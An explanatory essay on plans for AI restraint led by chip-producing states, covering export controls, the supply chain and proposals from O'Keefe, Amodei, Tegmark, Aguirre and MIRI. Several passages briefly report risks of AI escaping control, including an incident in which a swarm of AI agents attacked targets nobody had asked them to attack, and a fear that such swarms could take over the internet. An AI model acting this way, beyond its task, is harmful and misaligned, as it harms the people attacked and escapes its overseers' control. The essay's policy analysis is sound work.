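# AI restraint that starts with a coalition of chip-producing states

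## The problem of outsiders and the chip supply chain

Many proposals to slow or limit advanced AI aim for a treaty that every major power signs. A smaller number, called coalition-first plans here, start with fewer states. Under these plans, the United States and the allies that make advanced chips, or the machines for making them, would first accept binding limits on their own AI developers. They would then use their control of the chip supply to bring in the states that had stayed out, above all China, or to hold back those states' AI development. "Restraint" here means any binding limit, from a slower pace of development to a full halt. An "outsider" is a state that has not accepted the limits, or a developer under its jurisdiction.

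The plans answer the familiar objection that slowing down only works if everybody does it. Suppose American developers stop at some level of capability because they cannot yet control more capable systems, but a Chinese developer, say a year behind, keeps going and overtakes them. The dangerous system is then still built, perhaps a year later than it would have been, by developers who saw no reason to stop.

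That argument depends on the outsider being able to get everything it needs to keep going, which coalition-first plans are meant to prevent.

### Why the plans seize on compute

Training an advanced model takes algorithms, data and compute (the computing power used to train the model and later run it). Algorithms spread through papers, open-source code and engineers who change jobs, and no government can call them back. Data sets are files, which are easy to copy. Chips, which provide the compute, are physical objects that someone has to sell, and each can be in only one place at a time.

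*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on four properties of computing power. Large-scale training is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse them to a buyer, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or a finished model. Computing power is also easy to measure and report. Finally, a small number of firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, so a government that wants to control the flow of chips has few firms to monitor.

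Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, so a shortage of chips does not put a fixed ceiling on what an outsider can build, though it does mean the outsider has to make up more through ingenuity. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, cite a report that ChatGPT's training took 10,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek's claim to have matched the results with about 2,000 weaker ones. But DeepSeek's chips were also Nvidia's. Its R1 model ran on a type that the United States did not restrict until October 2023, so the episode is a poor test of what a Chinese developer could do without American hardware.

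### How an AI chip gets made, and who controls each step

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. The consulting firm Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches a customer, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

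Chip production begins with a design file. American firms lead in design, above all Nvidia, followed by AMD and cloud companies such as Google and Amazon that design chips for their own data centres. The software for laying out the circuits also comes mainly from American companies, such as Synopsys and Cadence. Design still offers little leverage over China, because Chinese firms can design AI chips themselves, as Huawei does with its Ascend line.

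Turning the file into silicon requires lithography, in which a machine prints the circuit pattern on a wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A chokepoint is a step that so few firms or states control that they can deny it to others, and EUV lithography is the narrowest one in the chain. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns and come from ASML and from Japan. ASML's own supply chain also has chokepoints. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) names the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf as key suppliers, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds Cymer, an American maker of light sources. The Dutch, German and American governments therefore all have some leverage over the supply of ASML's machines.

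Between lithography exposures, other tools deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. The main suppliers of these tools are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, whereas EUV machines have only one supplier. These companies have also had large sales in China to lose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024.

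TSMC of Taiwan does most of the fabrication and makes the AI processors that Nvidia and AMD sell. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other firms working near its level. A coalition without Taiwan would control the chip designs and the manufacturing machines but not the factories that use them to make chips.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service regard HBM as a key chokepoint for China's own AI chips. China reportedly pressed the United States to relax its controls on HBM during the 2025 trade talks, which supports this view.

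Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into a single unit. TSMC does much of this too, alongside specialist firms that assemble and test chips for others. Finally, manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers. This stage is far less concentrated. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta and American ones such as Dell and Supermicro compete for the work, with factories in many countries. Finished servers pass through many more hands than lithography machines do, so they are much harder to track.

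How soon a coalition's restrictions affect an outsider also depends on which part of the supply chain they cover. Refusing to sell finished chips slows the growth of the outsider's data centres within months. Refusing to sell lithography machines limits what its factories can make, but the effect takes years to appear. Restrictions on memory fall somewhere in between, because a stockpile can last for a while.

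The United States therefore has only partial control of the chain. Before the main export controls began, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued that the United States and six partners (Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany) together hold an advantage at nearly every step. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that Washington cannot slow China much unless the allies that make memory and equipment cooperate.

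### The legal tools

An export control is a legal rule that forbids selling listed goods, software or services to certain buyers, or requires a license to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for chips.

US export controls work mainly through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of controlled goods, and anyone who wants to send one of them to a restricted destination must first apply for a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses the application, while under case-by-case review it may approve it. The US government can therefore open or close a trade by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

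The Entity List names companies, institutes and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy, and selling to them requires a licence. Its weakness is that it covers only the buyers it names. Huawei, which is on the list, sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed licensing American technology after the sale.

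The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American tools or software. It covers a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai, because TSMC uses American tools and software to make it. BIS aimed the rule at Huawei's chip supply in 2020 and has widened it several times. The December 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, and "American-origin" includes any chip made with American machines. CSIS reads this as covering effectively every chip on earth. Countries whose own controls match the American ones are exempt, so the rule also pressures allies to adopt matching controls.

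Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have also needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American goods are involved. Chipmaking tools need constant servicing, so the rule can hurt even a factory that already has its machines.

### US chip controls from October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: the Biden administration requires licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
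- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands, after talks with Washington, restrict their own exports of chipmaking tools.
- October 2023: BIS redraws its thresholds to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the old ones.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools to the controls, and 140 firms to the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
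- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- September 2025: BIS extends the Entity List to companies that listed firms own by half or more, and in November suspends the change for a year.
- January 2026: BIS moves the more powerful Nvidia H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
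- May 2026: new guidance spells out how the licence requirements apply to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.
- July 2026: lawmakers move to put three chip-control measures into the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

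The defence bill measures are not yet law. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed them in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of them, the MATCH Act, would extend American equipment controls to European companies, despite objections from the Dutch and several other governments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the November rule, describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts". That unevenness is especially important for a coalition. An ally that gives up sales to match an American rule has to consider that Washington may drop it a few months later, and Beijing has reason to wait and see whether the rule lasts.

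### Denying, bargaining and attaching conditions

The same control can serve three purposes, and they pull against one another.

Denial means keeping chips, or the tools to make them, away from the outsider. It suits a coalition-first plan well because it doesn't need the outsider's consent, so it directly answers the objection about rivals. Critics reply that denial drives China to build its own chip industry. That effect is real but easy to overstate, because in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, Beijing had already set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030.

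Washington has repeatedly used its controls for bargaining, lifting or suspending them in return for something. In July 2025 it dropped a recent licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The suspended ownership rule has become part of the trade truce between the two countries, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported when BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China extended a suspension of its own for two months at the same time, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Chip controls can therefore win concessions from Beijing, but so far these have concerned magnets and trade. Once Washington has given up a control in return for magnets, it cannot offer to lift that control in return for limits on AI.

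Conditional supply means selling chips on terms that limit or reveal how the buyer uses them. The H200 sales are a modest example. BIS announced terms that include requiring the Chinese purchaser to have compliance procedures, such as customer screening, and requiring an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product. These terms cover who receives the chips and whether the hardware matches the seller's description. A restraint plan would need terms on what the buyer trains with the chips, which would be much more demanding.

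The coalition can impose conditions on an outsider, or bargain with it, only if the outsider wants what the coalition sells. An early CSET proposal was to deny China the machines needed to make advanced chips but keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial use. China would have stayed dependent on its suppliers, and they could still have withheld chips. Washington instead cut off the best chips first, then the tools for making chips, then the components for making those tools. It has since reopened part of the chip trade, with uneven results. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter but had since stopped shipping them. The conditions attached to those sales will lapse if the trade ends.

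### Controls adopted to keep a lead

None of the rules in the chronology limits what a developer in the United States may train. Their purpose is to keep America ahead. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The next administration reversed much of her policy on chip sales but kept the aim. In its January 2026 rule, which loosened the terms for the H200, BIS (2026) cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the November rule, which tightened those terms, as protecting "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

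A coalition-first plan would repurpose the existing export controls. The laws, the lists and much of the allied coordination are already in place, which is an advantage over a treaty that has to start from nothing. But China, as Bradford and colleagues describe its position, regards the controls as an attempt to contain its economic and military growth. The record so far gives it little reason to think otherwise. An American offer to hold back if China does the same would come from a government that has spent four years using these controls to stay ahead.

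## The proposals: who holds back first and what outsiders are asked to do

Turning the existing export controls into a plan for restraint requires a limit on the coalition's own companies and something to offer outsiders who accept it. Proposals made since 2024 differ on who should found the coalition, how much its members should give up and whether China can be left for later.

### Chips as the reward for joining

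Of the proposals, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) stays closest to existing alliances. Its title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe found a club with three commitments, open to most states willing to keep them.

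Members would regulate their own frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at the leading edge of capability. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The agreement would cover only models that had such capabilities, with rules on whether and how developers could deploy them. Governments would monitor the largest cloud providers to find out who was training frontier models. This restraint is mild, with no limit on model size and no pause. O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards open because researchers do not yet know how to solve all the safety problems involved.

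The members that profit most from frontier AI would also have to share their gains with the others, especially those in the Global South, for example through subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept shared chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then leave the agreement and keep them. The benefits therefore have to be generous enough to attract members but hard to keep after leaving, and O'Keefe does not claim to know how to design them.

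The remaining commitment is to stop outsiders from building, stealing or renting high-risk systems. Members would use cybersecurity rules and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and might later add controls on cloud computing and dangerous model weights. National regulators would apply common standards, and inspectors from a central body and other member states would check their work. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of chips.

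Countries therefore gain access to chips by joining and lose it by cheating. O'Keefe compares chips to highly enriched uranium in nuclear agreements, but admits that the comparison is imperfect because chips have far more harmless uses. Those uses make exclusion a stronger threat, since a country without AI chips could fall behind in medicine, banking and manufacturing, while an ordinary economy can run without enriched uranium. For the same reason, an excluded country is likely to see the policy as an economic attack.

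O'Keefe expects the plan to work best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may be tempted to go easy on their national champions, and that temptation has probably grown since 2024. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Singer describes American AI companies as central collaborators in US national security.

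O'Keefe does not settle whether China would be a member. He writes that the arrangement would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and were not admitted.

### Denying chips while scaling quickly

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a coalition that would have much the same members but would not restrain itself. Under this strategy, which he called an "entente", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support. Its rivals would eventually be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991",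 a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The entente makes outsiders the same offer as O'Keefe's proposal, and Amodei also compared it to Atoms for Peace. But it is not restraint in the sense used here, because its members accept no binding limit on their own development. Suppose the coalition is a year ahead of China and export controls stretch that lead to two years. If the coalition keeps scaling as fast as it can, it will build the first system that nobody can control on the same date as it would have without the controls, which only delay China.

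A defender could fairly answer that denial has to come first, because a country without a lead can't risk slowing down. But that makes denial a preparation for restraint, and somebody still has to decide when the preparation ends. The 2024 passage includes no such decision and ends with the rivals accepting the coalition's terms.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024), a physicist at MIT who has worked on AI safety since 2017, called the entente a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose badly if either one finishes. Tegmark argues that if the West pursues the strategy, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety to win. He also argues that companies are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least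 as well as people, than to knowing how to control it.

Tegmark's argument depends mostly on his claim about control. If developers working at full speed are likely to solve the control problem in time, the contest is an ordinary arms race again, and a lead is worth having. Tegmark notes that Amodei and other supporters of the entente accept that AI could escape control but, unlike him, expect to prevent it. One commenter on the post wrote that people who fear permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control tend to favour the entente, and those who fear loss of control more tend to reject it. Tegmark gives much less support for his forecast of how China would respond.

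His alternative starts with national law. He defines "tool AI" as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, and would let companies build as much of it as they like, provided it meets national safety standards. AGI would not meet those standards until its developers could guarantee its safety quantitatively, much as makers of jet engines have to show a very low failure rate. The standards would cover development as well as release for potentially uncontrollable systems. The United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. They could then harmonise their standards and together press other countries to follow.

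Under Tegmark's plan, the American and Chinese governments each restrain their own developers, whatever the other does, because neither wants an uncontrollable system built on its territory. Chips play no part in starting this arrangement. The plan answers the objection about outsiders only if both governments judge the danger in the same way. If Beijing concluded that its developers could keep control of AGI, or that the risk was worth taking, American standards would restrain only American companies, and the plan gives Washington no way to slow Chinese ones.

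### Plans with China among the founders

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, gives chips a central part. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, proposes hard caps on the computation used by any one AI system: 10²⁷ operations to train it and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. He argues that the supply chain for advanced chips is so concentrated that a handful of firms could make these limits verifiable.

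Export controls, which have suppliers refuse particular buyers, depend on this same concentration. Aguirre's cap would instead need suppliers to help count everyone's computation, including that of American companies, and every important supplier would have to take part. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML can help account for the chips they design, make or supply the machines for. Only Beijing can require the same of Huawei and the Chinese factories that make its processors, which is one reason the plan needs China as a founder.

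The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, wants a much stricter limit. Its Technical Governance Team drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, well above that limit. People could still use existing models.

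Members would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into registered facilities, where inspectors could monitor its use. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed limit on computation.

Members would refuse AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay out. The draft also allows members to take protective action against a dangerous AI programme anywhere, including force as a last resort. Having China inside the coalition therefore reduces the problem of outsiders but does not remove it. The remaining outsiders have far less capacity to make chips, and the two strongest powers would be acting together against them. The drafters concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

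### A coalition of middle powers

Under another plan, middle powers would start the agreement instead of the United States or China. These are countries with economic and diplomatic weight that do not lead in AI. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of the world's GDP and population. The members might then have to press both the United States and China to accept limits.

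Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany supply much of what an AI chip requires, but together have less than 4% of the world's people. Adding the rest of the European Union and the United Kingdom brings the total to less than 10%. To meet the population threshold, the coalition would need India or several other populous countries before its agreement took effect. Their membership would give it a better claim to speak for the world, but would make it slower to assemble than a club of chip suppliers.

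A coalition of chip-producing states could have leverage over Washington if the right countries joined, because American developers depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. But these countries also depend on the United States. ASML's light sources come from an American company, the American foreign direct product rule reaches most chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. Members have little frontier AI of their own to give up, but they would take on a large risk of retaliation.

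### From an open letter to draft legislation

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. By mid-September, close to 1,400 had signed, according to Leicht and Singer. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

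In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories asked for mechanisms to be prepared for future coordination, not for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and connected it with the government's recent actions toward two of the companies. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. Washington had already used export law to impose a binding limit on an American developer, though the limit applied to access to finished models and lasted only weeks.

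The employees had a reason to go to the government instead of their own managers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that they might soon need to slow down, but that no company could risk doing so alone. This is the objection about China on a smaller scale, except that American companies share a government that could bind them all.

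On 12 September Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to do much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

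The essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
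3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace.

The coalition and the policy of denying chips to China are much the same as in the entente of 2024, but the proposal now limits the members too. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei's essay argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed by more. A longer lead, which export controls help to provide, would therefore allow a longer slowdown.

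Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds this argument incomplete. A country can lead in model performance but trail in robotics, manufacturing or military use, so a lead in one area may not translate into power. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI systems may escape human control while treating China's systems as obedient instruments of the state. Bauschard somewhat overstates the contradiction, because Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run alignment risks (the risk that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend). But the military danger Amodei describes does depend on Chinese systems obeying Beijing.

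In a discussion for Carnegie, Leicht argues that to turn the September plan into a binding limit, the companies first have to agree on what to limit, such as their models' capabilities or their use of computing power. They then need a way to check compliance, and a government willing to remove legal barriers to coordination and write the limit into law. Some argue that the president could use antitrust law to prevent the companies from coordinating at all.

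The White House chose a voluntary arrangement, an accord that the companies signed there on 29 September. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from coordination to legislation. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule for pacing the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that under the speed limit, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

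Under the testing rules, the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) considers the combination close to a licence to train. Parekh writes that Amodei suggested two methods for the pacing rule in September. One was to limit the compute companies use for capabilities research. The other was to block any model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

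A limit on capability is harder to extend abroad than a limit on compute. Governments could check a compute limit partly by counting chips and watching data centres, as Aguirre proposes. To enforce a capability limit, somebody has to test the model, usually inside the company that built it. China would have to admit evaluators to its laboratories, or the coalition would have to trust Chinese test results.

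Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days before using a new model to develop the next, according to Parekh, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published a memo calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Parekh notes that the memo names no role for government and no means of enforcement. As of early December, Washington had passed no new law since Amodei's first essay, according to VandeHei and Allen, so the companies' restraint has been voluntary and any of them can reverse it.

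### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can spread over a single family of models but a business that makes many small custom models cannot. Sacks had already objected to the premise behind such rules in September, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

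VandeHei and Allen answer that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards. This is an awkward reply to Sacks, because extending the rules to small models would impose the costs he complains about. A better answer is that the proposal, as Parekh describes it, requires tests and risk assessments for frontier models, so most custom business models would be exempt if Congress defined that category carefully. Sacks still has a point about new companies trying to reach the frontier, which would bear the costs.

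Other parts of Amodei's plan do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. An industry that had captured its regulator would normally want protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that compliance should not shield companies from liability and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz supports both positions but complains that Anthropic's safety standards remain "woefully inadequate" while the company races towards superintelligence.

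Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies for a different reason. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A government-enforced law would address much of that objection, but Sacks opposes such a law.

If the states that lead in AI write the rules, a state that is behind may have the same suspicion, that the rules are meant to keep it behind. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to the ministry's fierce opposition to any American containment of China's economy.

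### Starting with China or without it

The plans divide mainly over whether China has to be a founder. The table sets them side by side.

| Plan | Founders | Limit on members | Use of chips | What outsiders face | Intended end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace, O'Keefe | United States and democratic allies | Safety standards for dangerous models | Reward and penalty | Benefits if they join, no chips if they refuse | Common rules and shared benefits |
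| Entente, Amodei (2024) | Democracies | None | Denial | Benefits for supporters, isolation for rivals | Lasting democratic advantage |
| Tool AI, Tegmark | United States and China, each separately | No AGI without proof of control | None at the start | Later pressure from both powers | Controllable AI everywhere |
| Compute caps, Aguirre | United States and China | Caps on training and running | Verification | The same caps | No uncontrolled AGI |
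| Draft agreement, MIRI | United States and China | Halt to large training runs and dangerous research | Monitoring and denial | No chips, force as a last resort | No superintelligence until it is safe |
| Middle-power plan | States with 20% of world GDP and population | Limits on their own AI | Possible leverage | Pressure, perhaps on Washington too | Both superpowers accept limits |
| Pacing, Amodei (2026) | Companies and governments in democracies | Slower progress, within their lead | Denial, to protect the lead | Talks, with export controls still in place | Safety work keeps up with capability |

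A coalition without China can begin with a law in one country. It can use existing controls and find out whether evaluators and thresholds work before asking others to accept them. But the restraint may not last, because on Amodei's reasoning the members have to speed up again once their lead is gone, unless China has agreed to something by then.

Amodei's plan also gives China less reason to agree than O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, which offers member states access to chips. In his November essay, Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he backs three chip-control bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The controls protect the lead that makes the slowdown possible. But if they stay in place whatever China does, the United States cannot offer to lift them in exchange for China accepting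 limits. China would have to be persuaded by the danger of AI itself, another concession or a threat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal.

If China is a founder, the limits can be stricter and last longer, because neither country has to hold back while the other catches up. But the coalition cannot begin until the American and Chinese governments agree, and neither is close to agreeing. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Until then, a plan that requires China's agreement puts no new limits on American developers.

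The difference between the two approaches would shrink if China learned to make enough advanced chips of its own. O'Keefe's coalition could no longer threaten China with exclusion, and Aguirre's few firms could no longer account for most of the world's AI computation without Chinese help.

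## How a lead in computing power pays for slowing down

A coalition that slows down before China has agreed to anything relies on being ahead. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be in front. It could build such a lead by speeding up, but the faster it went, the less time it would have to be careful. Export controls avoid part of that trade-off by holding China back instead. Amodei added that the approach might be futile.

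### The catch-up formula

Suppose the coalition leads by L months, meaning that it would need L months at full pace to get from the rival's level to its own. It then slows to a fraction s of its full pace. The rival progresses at r on the same scale, so r = 1 means that it moves as fast as the coalition would at full speed. Each month the coalition adds s months' worth of progress and the rival adds r, and the gap shrinks by the difference. If r is greater than s, the rival draws level after

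L / (r − s) months.

If r is equal to s or smaller, the rival never catches up.

In an illustrative case, a coalition with an 8-month lead slows to half speed. A rival moving at the coalition's original speed (r = 1) catches up after 8 / 0.5 = 16 months. In that time, the coalition makes progress that would have taken 8 months at full speed, so slowing down gives it 8 extra months for safety work. A rival at r = 0.7 takes 8 / 0.2 = 40 months to catch up, which gives the coalition 20 extra months.

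| Rival's pace (r) | Months until the rival draws level | Extra months for the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.83 | about 24 | about 12 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 or less | never | no limit |

Denying chips to the rival lowers r. In the example, slowing the rival by 30% makes the lead last two and a half times as long, because the lead shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between the two speeds, which falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

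When the rival matches the coalition's full pace (r = 1), the extra time equals the lead, however much the coalition slows. With an 8-month lead, a complete halt lasts 8 months, and half speed spreads the same 8 extra months over 16. When r = 0.7, a gentler slowdown gains more time. A halt would gain only about 11 months, while half speed would gain 20, because the slowdown lasts longer and the rival makes less progress each month than the coalition would have made at full pace.

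A coalition that wants to stay in front would stop slowing down before its lead reached zero. In Amodei's example, it uses only 6 months of its 24-month lead, enough for a year at half speed against a rival at r = 1. He now hopes for an extra year or two. A coalition at half speed with an 8-month lead could gain one extra year only if its rival were no faster than about r = 0.83, and two only if the rival were no faster than about 0.67.

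### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. A statistical model estimates how difficult each test is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones, then finds the ability level that best explains each AI model's results. A hard test therefore provides more information about a strong model than an easy one does. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

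In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) applied this method to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. Its preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave a lag of about six months. The Artificial Analysis Index, another popular ranking, put the lag at only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but it gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each test. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Epoch's index is the better guide to general ability, while the Artificial Analysis Index comes closer to measuring everyday usefulness.

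Both of these figures describe the past. A coalition considering a stop needs to know how long its rival would take to reach the coalition's present position, which is harder to estimate. scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, after about 11 months if the national trend held, or just under nine if the fastest-improving Chinese companies kept up their pace. These are extrapolations from a small number of models.

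Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap in scores had shrunk to 6% in June from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Neither number can go into the formula, because scores on a test with a maximum mark bunch together as models approach the maximum. The percentage can therefore fall while the lag in months stays the same.

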